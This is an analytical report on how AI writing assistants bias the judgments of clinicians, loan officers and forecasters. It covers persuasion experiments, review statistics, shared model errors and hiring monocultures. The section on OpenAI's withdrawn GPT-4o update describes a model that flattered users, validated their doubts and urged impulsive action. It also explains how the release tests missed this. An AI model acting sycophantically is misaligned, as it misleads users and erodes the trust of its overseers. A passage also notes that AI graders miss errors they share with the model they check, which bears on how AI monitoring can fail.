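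Answering first gives the organization a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer to that case. Naaman similarly turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. But Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first on every trial and still absorbed the AI's bias over time, so answering first would need to be combined with other safeguards.

### How well the results apply to office work

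Jakesch and colleagues made the assistant's bias strong to find out how much influence was possible. In a sample of its complete sentences, 86% supported the intended side. An assistant that writes "short but clean" instead of "clean but short" has a much weaker slant, and its effect on opinions could be much smaller, or too small to detect.

Nearly all the participants were volunteers recruited online who had little at stake. Employees who must defend their decisions may read more carefully, though they may also be busier. The experiments covered single tasks that mostly took minutes, and the researchers measured opinions soon afterward. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the shift in the 2026 essay experiments lasts for weeks or months, or whether repeated use would add to it. Glickman and Sharot found that bias grew from block to block, but they did not test whether it lasted. In employees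 who use an assistant every day, the effect could grow well beyond half a point, or it could fade overnight and return with each day's use.

The essay experiments also come largely from one circle of researchers. The 2026 experiments are a useful replication because they used new topics and newer models and measured participants' earlier opinions. A replication by an independent team would make the finding more secure. People don't always adopt an AI's errors, and there is evidence that forecasting crowds did not.

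UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid, and liked* describes an experiment that is closer to an office decision, because it measured salary offers instead of answers on an opinion scale. Evaluators wrote about two job candidates, Jennifer and John, with the help of AI suggestions. When the suggestions were neutral or described Jennifer as warm, evaluators offered her significantly less than John. When the suggestions described her as analytical and confident, the gap largely disappeared. The wording of the suggestions produced this change, which many employers would welcome, without any decision to pay women more.

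### Assistants that nobody made biased

Glickman and Sharot also tested an unmodified product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men, far above their share of the profession. One hundred people then chose which of six faces, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. Some next looked at the generated images for a second and a half each, while a comparison group looked at abstract patterns. Those who saw the generated images then chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. The comparison group's choices did not change significantly. So an ordinary AI product can shift judgments without anyone intending it to, at least for a few minutes, although people in this experiment looked at pictures and did not write anything.

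The best evidence about unmodified writing assistants concerns the text and its readers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

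Readers who did not know about the AI rated writers as more extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident by 7.8 points, when they read the AI versions. No two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure, so the models share this bias and switching vendors would probably not remove it. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, yet they approved the text. In a follow-up, a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not lead people to edit more.

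The writers who had sounded least confident in their own words changed most, gaining about 18 points, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three. If an officer has doubts about a file but the assistant's draft makes her sound sure, her supervisor has less reason to take a second look.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) instead found a shift toward neutrality in essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who had none. The studies' results may differ because the assistants received different instructions. Röttger and colleagues' writers gave the assistant at least a rating of how far they agreed with a proposition, so it had a position to argue for. A model that gets only an open question may take no side by default. An assistant could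 therefore strengthen opinions in one part of an organization's work and weaken them in another.

Neither study measured whether the writers' own opinions changed. Röttger and colleagues did find that readers moved 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale toward the position in an AI version than toward that in a human one. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot, and was not significant where it had changed that impression little. Case notes have readers too, so an assistant could influence the next officer to open a file even if the officer who approved the note never changed her mind.

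## What does checking each output catch, and what does it miss?

People who check AI drafts catch some errors, but in experiments they have missed many, including dangerous ones. Even a reader who caught every error would not notice a small bias spread over thousands of drafts, because no single draft contains enough evidence of it.

### Twenty physicians and four flawed drafts

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of check in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 practicing primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply to review and edit. Four of the replies had serious faults, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs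 of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, according to Epocrates, and seven to nine (35–45%) sent the flawed reply without any edits. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the flawed replies, and only one physician corrected all four.

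Physicians can edit a draft without catching its errors. For each flawed reply, at least 13 physicians left the error in place, but at most nine sent the reply unedited, so at least four edited the reply and still sent the error. A clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have wrongly counted these replies as well checked.

The experiment was small, and the patients were fictitious. Physicians might read more carefully when a real child is ill, or less carefully at the end of a long day. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

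*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

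Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers would miss a larger share of a more accurate assistant's errors, though fewer errors could still get through overall. Suppose an assistant makes an error in 20% of its drafts and reviewers miss half of those errors, so that 10% of the final messages contain one. A better assistant makes an error in only 2% of its drafts, but reviewers miss nine out of ten. Far fewer of the final messages contain an error, but review lowers the rate only from 2% to 1.8%.

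### Clinicians in live pilots used few drafts

When hospitals tried AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of which took place in working health record systems. Average use in the pilots was no higher than 20%. In one pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found low use, and clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts they used.

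How often people use AI drafts depends partly on how good the drafts are. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients overall. Their use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved the model's instructions.

These pilots make the results of Biro and colleagues less alarming. The physicians in the experiment had to review every draft, whereas clinicians in the pilots could ignore a draft and start with a blank reply. Ignoring a draft is a strict form of review, and it presumably kept many poor drafts from reaching patients. But figures on how often clinicians used and edited drafts don't show how many errors remained in the messages they sent.

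Low use may also be temporary. The live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed all used GPT-4 inside Epic's health records software. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale, Epic's drafts scored 2.95, while drafts based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the GPT-4.1 and Gemini drafts would need less editing, and newer models have been released since.

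*Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation* (Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22,157 messages that a simpler system suggested for kidney transplant patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Staff sent 72% of the suggestions unchanged and 4% after editing. Three nurses handled most of the messages. The system filled in templates that clinicians had approved, which left little room for fabricated content.

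The nurses used 98% of the suggested appointment reminders but only 20% of the suggested messages about abnormal readings. When they edited those messages, they often added facts about the patient that the system did not have. Overall use of the suggestions rose from roughly 60% in the first months to about 90% at the end. The nurses may have learned which suggestions they could trust, or they may have begun to read the suggestions less closely.

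Some reviewers also edit much more than others. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a pilot in which an AI drafted notes of clinic visits. Physicians left 15% of the notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words, but the average change for individual physicians ranged from 2% to 69%. These figures come from only 960 of the 7,545 notes.

### Twice as many code changes, but no larger share reversed

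A study of programmers gives another reason not to expect a flood of plain errors. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Pull requests that reversed an earlier change also increased, but more slowly than the total, so their share fell slightly.

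Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

These figures can't show how much human review was contributing. The AI-written code may have been good, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. He and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals are a coarse measure. Developers reverse a change when they notice a fault and trace it to that change. If each change makes the code only slightly harder to maintain, they may find no single change to reverse, even though the whole product gets worse.

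### What is hard to see in one draft

Faults that appear in the text are easier to check than omissions. Williams (2026) makes this distinction for legal work in *From Process to Evidence*. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a database, but nothing in a draft shows that an important precedent is missing. To find the omission, the lawyer has to redo the research the AI was meant to do. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch such omissions "even in principle".

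Reviewers can catch omissions in some kinds of work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Five of the 20 noticed that the reply about the sick child had missed the ketoacidosis. They had the parent's short message in front of them and knew what its symptoms could mean. A loan officer who reads a one-page summary of a 200-page file has a harder task, because the missing fact could be anywhere in the file.

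Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes do add material. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements in 200 notes. These counts don't distinguish adding a missing symptom from adding a missing word, and they can't include omissions the clinicians didn't notice.

AI checkers have particular trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues took clinical notes, removed, added or altered one fact in each, and asked AI models to score the flawed and intact versions. A model that guessed would score the flawed version lower half the time. Across eight setups, the models did so 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% when one was missing. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript of the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive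 of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

Human authors leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection most discrepancies were missing facts. But clinicians with different habits may leave out different things. If a hundred of them use the same assistant, their notes may all lack the same kind of fact. For example, if the assistant tends to omit what patients say about the cost of their medicine, a hospital could conclude that few of its patients worry about cost.

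An assistant can also shift the emphasis of a message without leaving out or misstating any fact. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, AI replies to cancer patients contained more education and less direct action than physicians' replies. Physicians in a live pilot complained that some drafts focused too much on visits. Suggesting an appointment is reasonable in any one reply, but a clinic that does so in thousands may fill its schedule with patients who needed only a short answer.

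A draft also frames the problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI's draft attributed the nausea to getting used to the drug and suggested she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer checking the draft only for false statements might have found none. The researchers analyzed 146,000 patient-physician conversations and found that AI replies often failed to ask follow-up questions.

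The physician in that example did catch the problem. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a similar case, in which a physician kept the first paragraph of a draft word for word but added information about the patient to the second. People can fix a draft's content when they already have their own idea of what the answer should contain.

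The choice of options works similarly. Suppose an assistant in the lending office ends its summary with two options, approving the full loan or approving a smaller one. Both are legitimate, but an officer who would have refused the loan now has to think of refusing on her own. Some of the writing experiments found that an assistant changed people's views even when they accepted none of its text. If that also happens to the officer over time, she may think of refusing less often.

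### Why a perfect reader misses a small bias

Suppose an officer in the lending office compares every summary with its file and corrects every wrong or missing fact. She leaves the phrase "short but clean" alone because it is accurate, and her approval rate on borderline cases rises from 50% to 53%. She might hope to notice the rise by counting her approvals at the end of the year.

She decides only 100 such cases a year, however, and chance moves her rate much more than the assistant does. If each case has a probability *p* of approval, the standard deviation of the rate over *n* cases is:

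√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

Her rate therefore has a standard deviation of about five percentage points from year to year even when nothing has changed, so it will be between 40% and 60% in about 95% of years. A three-point rise is only 0.6 standard deviations.

Suppose she raises an alarm whenever her rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%, which is the usual 5% level of significance. By this rule she would raise a false alarm in 5% of ordinary years. If *Z* is a standard bell-curve variable, the chance that she raises one when her true rate is 53% is:

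P(Z > 1.96 − 0.6) + P(Z < −1.96 − 0.6) ≈ 0.087 + 0.005 ≈ 9%

An alarm is therefore only slightly more likely with the biased assistant than without it. The calculation also assumes that she knows her old rate was exactly 50%. If she has only last year's 100 cases for comparison, the chance of an alarm falls to about 7%. Even with a known rate of 50%, she would need about 2,180 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which would take her nearly 22 years.

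The office as a whole has much more data. Over 10,000 cases the standard deviation is half a point, so a three-point rise stands out clearly. But the total can't show whether the assistant caused the rise or this year's applicants were stronger. To find out, the office could choose cases at random to handle without the assistant, as an *unassisted comparison group*, and compare approval rates. The number of cases it would need in each group is approximately:

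n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the approval rates without and with the assistant. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 50% and 53%, the formula gives about 4,350 cases in each group, or 8,700 in total, out of the 10,000 that the office decides in a year.

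| Rise in approval rate, from 50% | Chance that one officer detects it in 100 cases | Cases needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 52% | about 385 |
| 5 points | 17% | about 1,560 |
| 3 points | 9% | about 4,350 |
| 1 point | 5% | about 39,200 |

The number of cases needed to detect a bias grows with the inverse square of its size, so a bias one-third as large takes about nine times as many cases. An office that decides 10,000 cases a year could detect a three-point bias within the year but would need almost eight years to detect a one-point bias, and it would probably have changed its assistant several times by then.

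The formula assumes that the outcome of one case doesn't affect another and that the office assigns cases at random. If officers chose which cases to handle with the assistant, they might use it for the long files, and the comparison would mix the assistant's effect with the effect of length. Assigning officers instead of cases would require a larger sample, because some officers are stricter than others. If their underlying approval rates vary with a standard deviation of five points, the office would need roughly twice as many cases, or about 87 officers in each group, but it has only 100 officers in total.

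Having each officer handle both kinds of case avoids that problem, but the officers may apply what they learn from the assistant to their unassisted cases. The two approval rates would then move closer together, and the office would underestimate the assistant's effect.

Larger changes are easy to see in totals. After the Charité introduced its system, the number of messages staff sent to transplant patients rose from fewer than 200 a month to more than 1,000. A nurse approving a single reminder would not have seen this increase, but anyone who looked at the monthly count would have. Roller and colleagues caution that they can't establish the cause from these records.

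### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

Counting helps only if the organization counts the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after favorable user ratings and test results. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release, because the model's replies had become *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

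OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it acknowledges sometimes favor more agreeable replies. It also made several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

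The update also did well in tests before release. OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of the model's behavior, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one among real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

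A user who clicks thumbs-up has read one reply and approved it, which is close to per-output review. They may have good reason to like an encouraging answer to their own question, but they cannot see that the model is encouraging nearly everyone. The A/B test covered many replies, but it mostly added up users' approval. The lending office would learn just as little about its 300 extra approvals by asking officers whether they liked the summaries.

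This bias was much stronger than a three-point lean, and OpenAI recognized it within days from early use and feedback. The testers' unease also suggests people who spend a long time with a model can sense a pattern that the measurements miss. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let such impressions block a release even when A/B results look good.

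## Do the shifts cancel out across many people?

When an organization averages or adds up people's judgments, their independent mistakes mostly cancel, but a bias they all share remains however many people are involved. An assistant that reduces individual mistakes but gives everyone the same bias can therefore make the typical decision in an office more accurate while making the office's totals less accurate.

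### Why independent errors shrink in an average

Suppose officers in the lending office estimate the value of houses that applicants offer as security. If one officer's figure is $8,000 too high and another's is $4,000 too low, the two figures are on average only $2,000 too high.

In general, an officer's error is *b* + *u*, where *b* is the part that everyone shares and *u* is the officer's own scatter, which is zero on average. The average of *n* such errors is:

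b + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Let the scatter have standard deviation *s*, so its variance is *s*². Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the *n* *u* terms has variance *ns*². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves *s*²/*n*. The standard deviation of the average is the square root of this, *s*/√*n*. If individual estimates have a scatter of $10,000, the average of 100 estimates has a scatter of $1,000, and the average of 1,000 has a scatter of about $320.

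The shared part does not shrink, because *n* copies of *b* add up to *nb*, and dividing by *n* gives *b* again. The mean squared error of the average is therefore:

b² + s²/n

### How many independent judgments a group is worth

Errors can also be partly shared. All the officers might overvalue houses near a new railway station but disagree about the worth of a new kitchen. The correlation *r* between two officers' errors measures how much they share. It is 0 if knowing one officer's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always rise and fall together.

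If every pair of errors has the same correlation, the variance of the average is *s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. An average of *m* independent judgments would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judgments with a correlation of *r* = 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent ones. A hundred count as about 3.3, and so do a thousand, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At this correlation, a view that a director hears from ten officers has the support of fewer than three independent opinions, though the director might think it well supported. Journals also collect several reviews of a paper to get independent opinions, and those reviews may have become less independent too.

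### Better decisions, worse totals

Suppose that without an assistant, the officers' valuations have no shared bias and a standard deviation of $10,000. With the assistant, they have a shared bias of $3,000 and a standard deviation of $7,000. In thousands of dollars, the mean squared error for a single house falls from 10² = 100 to 3² + 7² = 58. If the errors follow a bell curve, the share of valuations that are wrong by more than $20,000 falls from 4.6% to 0.8%.

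The assistant can improve the officers' valuations without being more accurate than they are. The same figures would result if its valuations were always $10,000 too high, as large as the typical officer's error, and each officer moved 30% of the way toward them. The assistant would then add 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000 of error to each valuation, and the officers' own scatter would shrink to 0.7 × $10,000 = $7,000. Combining two imperfect opinions is often more accurate than relying on either one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research, describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident, though the study did not establish why.

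The advantage disappears as the office combines more valuations:

| Number of valuations averaged | Typical error without the assistant ($ thousands) | Typical error with the assistant ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. With six or more valuations, the unassisted average is more accurate, though at six the difference is tiny. Over 1,000 houses, the office's estimate of their total value would typically be wrong by about $316,000 without the assistant and by about $3 million with it.

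In the theory of combined forecasts, the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of the members around their average, as Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. For the 1,000 valuations, the assistant reduces the average squared error from 100 to 58, but it also reduces the spread from about 100 to about 49. The office therefore loses more in disagreement that would have canceled (about 51 points) than it gains in individual accuracy (42 points).

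### Which tasks resemble which case

Much casework resembles the first row of the table. If an officer undervalues one applicant's house and the office refuses the loan, overvaluing somebody else's house doesn't help that applicant. Each error in a diagnosis or an insurance payment likewise does its own harm. In such work, scatter is harmful even when it averages to zero, and an assistant that reduces it may well be worth having even if it introduces a small bias.

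Reserves, budgets and statistics resemble the last row. A finance director setting aside money for bad loans needs the total value of the security and has little use for the value of any particular house. A charity also needs a total when it adds up its caseworkers' estimates of need to plan next year's spending. The approval rate in the earlier example is also an average, which is why a slight lean in the summaries' wording could add 300 approvals.

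A uniform bias matters less when scores are used for ranking. If the office has money for 50 loans and chooses the 50 applicants with the highest scores, adding three points to everybody's score doesn't change who gets a loan, and less scatter helps the office choose the right 50. But if the assistant adds three points only for applicants who write fluently, they move up the list and push others down.

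Several people may also judge the same case, as when three officers value one expensive house. If all three consult an assistant whose figure for that house is $10,000 too high, the error pushes all three valuations up, so averaging them does not cancel it. The assistant may still have no overall bias. If it values the next house $10,000 too low, the two errors cancel in the year's total.

Two assumptions in the calculation favor the unassisted officers. The first is that they share no bias. People usually share some, since they read the same news and trained in the same offices. If the unassisted officers also valued houses $3,000 too high, the assistant would improve both single valuations and totals. The second assumption is that nobody corrects the assistant's bias. If the houses were later sold, about 43 sale prices would give the office an 80% chance of detecting a $3,000 bias. The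 office could then subtract its estimate of the bias from later valuations, which it can't do with scatter. After a correction based on 43 sales, the total for the next 1,000 houses would still typically be wrong by about $1.1 million, compared with $3 million without the correction and $316,000 without the assistant. The office would need about 960 sale prices before its corrected total was as accurate as the unassisted one.

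However, many judgments can't be checked against a later result such as a sale price. An office doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, or how a case note should have balanced two considerations. Vendors also change their assistants, so a correction may soon be out of date. A change to the model can reach all its users at once, as the GPT-4o update did, whereas officers' own leanings usually change one person at a time.

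### Different models make many of the same mistakes

Could a panel restore its independence by using several assistants? Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested over 350 models for shared errors. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

On Helm, a public comparison of models run by Stanford, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. An organization that replaces two assistants with more accurate ones should get fewer errors,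 but the two new assistants may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

Comparing models with random guessing makes the overlap in their wrong answers look somewhat worse than it is, because people answering independently would also tend to choose the more tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

They also had one model grade another's answers. The grader gave weaker models too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. This is a problem for offices that use a second AI to check an assistant's drafts, since the checker is most likely to miss the errors the two models share.

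*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how much AI models share forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The error was the estimated probability minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the formula's result for an unlimited number of such models.

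The training data for some of the models probably included the outcomes, since all three models were correct and almost certain on 27% of the questions. Leaving those questions out raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78.

Part of the 0.77 correlation would arise even without any shared flaw. If two people independently give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.9. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people in a forecasting crowd, but that range comes from earlier research, and a comparison on the same questions would be more reliable.

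The models also shared a bias toward "yes", overestimating its chance by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation does not include this bias, because the standard calculation first subtracts each model's average error. The bias matters more than the correlation when an office adds up forecasts, but both matter when it asks three models about the same event.

The training that makes models helpful may be one cause of the overlap. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies were right 66–70% of the time, no better than a single copy.

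The researchers then compared the same models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to produce answers like those that raters preferred. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This fits the writing experiment, in which InstructGPT, tuned on human feedback, made people's essays more alike but plain GPT-3 did not.

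Mixing model families reduced the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered it nearly as much, to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy. These models were small by current standards, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the models' errors more alike.

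Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic found a similar pattern in newer models. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made much the same forecasts, while Grok 4 differed more. The researchers looked for the best combination of five forecasts from these four models and one they had trained themselves. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five models, but leaving it out lowered the combination's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other.

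Using several models therefore helps, but much less than one would expect from the number of models. An organization that wants a second opinion should look for a system that makes different mistakes from the first, and may have to accept slightly lower accuracy to get it.

### Forecasters did not visibly absorb the models' errors

Models that share errors affect an organization only if its people adopt those errors. Spiro looked for signs of such adoption in two further studies and found none.

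The first covered 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after January 2023. The forecasts had moved toward the language models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved toward what eventually happened, as forecasts should when news comes in, and the models' predictions tended in the same direction. After accounting for the outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the distance toward the models' predictions, which could easily be chance.

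The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. It had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the plausible range ran from a 2.7% move away from the models to a 7.3% move toward them. The test also came within about two months of ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters could have made a habit of consulting it and the models whose predictions Spiro used did not yet exist.

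For the other study, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared the crowd's average error in each with the models'. If people were absorbing the models' errors, the two patterns should have become more alike after ChatGPT's release. Their correlation was already high before the release, at 0.87, and fell to −0.28 afterward. With only five subjects and 60 questions from the later period, that drop could be chance.

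The crowd's biases before ChatGPT were similar to the models', though this finding rests on the same five subjects. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. Spiro attributes the similarity to human biases that the models learned from their training data. If so, an assistant may often push an office in a direction it already leaned, and a comparison that assumes unbiased staff will exaggerate the harm.

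Metaculus forecasters differ from most office workers. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had good reason to trust themselves, and they eventually learn whether they were right. The website also publishes the median forecast, which would barely move if a minority copied a model. An officer who accepts most of an assistant's wording and seldom learns the outcome has less protection from the assistant's influence.

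### Rejections that follow an applicant from employer to employer

Shared errors can also affect people who deal with many organizations. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job.

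In the simulation, greater accuracy also outweighed the loss of variety. As a group, firms hired the best-rated applicants most reliably when each used one of the latest models, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the vendor pymetrics' records of 3.4 million real people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and an algorithm trained for each position either recommended them or did not. This was automated screening, rather than an assistant drafting something for a person to approve. Employers usually rejected applicants the algorithm did not recommend, probably without anyone reading their applications.

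Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, and among those who applied for ten, 4% were recommended for none. Both figures are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent. As a rough guide, the algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and at that rate about 3% of applicants would be rejected in all four of four independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate.

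The algorithms mostly differed from position to position, but they used the same information about each applicant, because pymetrics reused game results for 330 days. In a further simulation, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the algorithms. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But applicants who applied within a realistic range of jobs needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

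It is hard to say how much of this was error. An applicant with weak skills would fail repeatedly even if the evaluators were independent and accurate, and the researchers had no separate measure of skill. They compared their data with an earlier experiment in which experimenters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. There, rejections did look independent, but the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removes one of the main reasons for employers to agree. As Bana says in an interview with Smith (2026), *Q&A*, the researchers' study contains no causal evidence.

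The hiring data also show that biases can cancel in a total without canceling for the people affected. US guidelines call for scrutiny when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Better results in other positions raised the overall ratio but did not help the applicants turned down for these.

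A drafting assistant would probably link officers' decisions less tightly, because officers add their own knowledge and can disagree with the assistant. The strength of the link would depend on how often they do.

### When the files start to teach the staff

The discussion so far has treated each judgment as separate. But people in an organization use earlier documents as sources for new ones, so a bias in those documents can influence the people who would otherwise have corrected it. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) built a simple simulation of how an organization and its members learn from each other.

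The world in March's model consists of 30 facts, each true or false. Fifty people start with a random belief, or no belief, about each fact. The organization has a "code" that represents its rules, norms and accepted truths and starts with no beliefs. In each period, people who disagree with the code on a fact adopt its view with a probability that March calls the socialization rate. At the same time, the code moves toward the majority view of the people who are right about more facts than it is. Nobody observes the world directly. In the end everybody agrees with the code, whether or not it is right.

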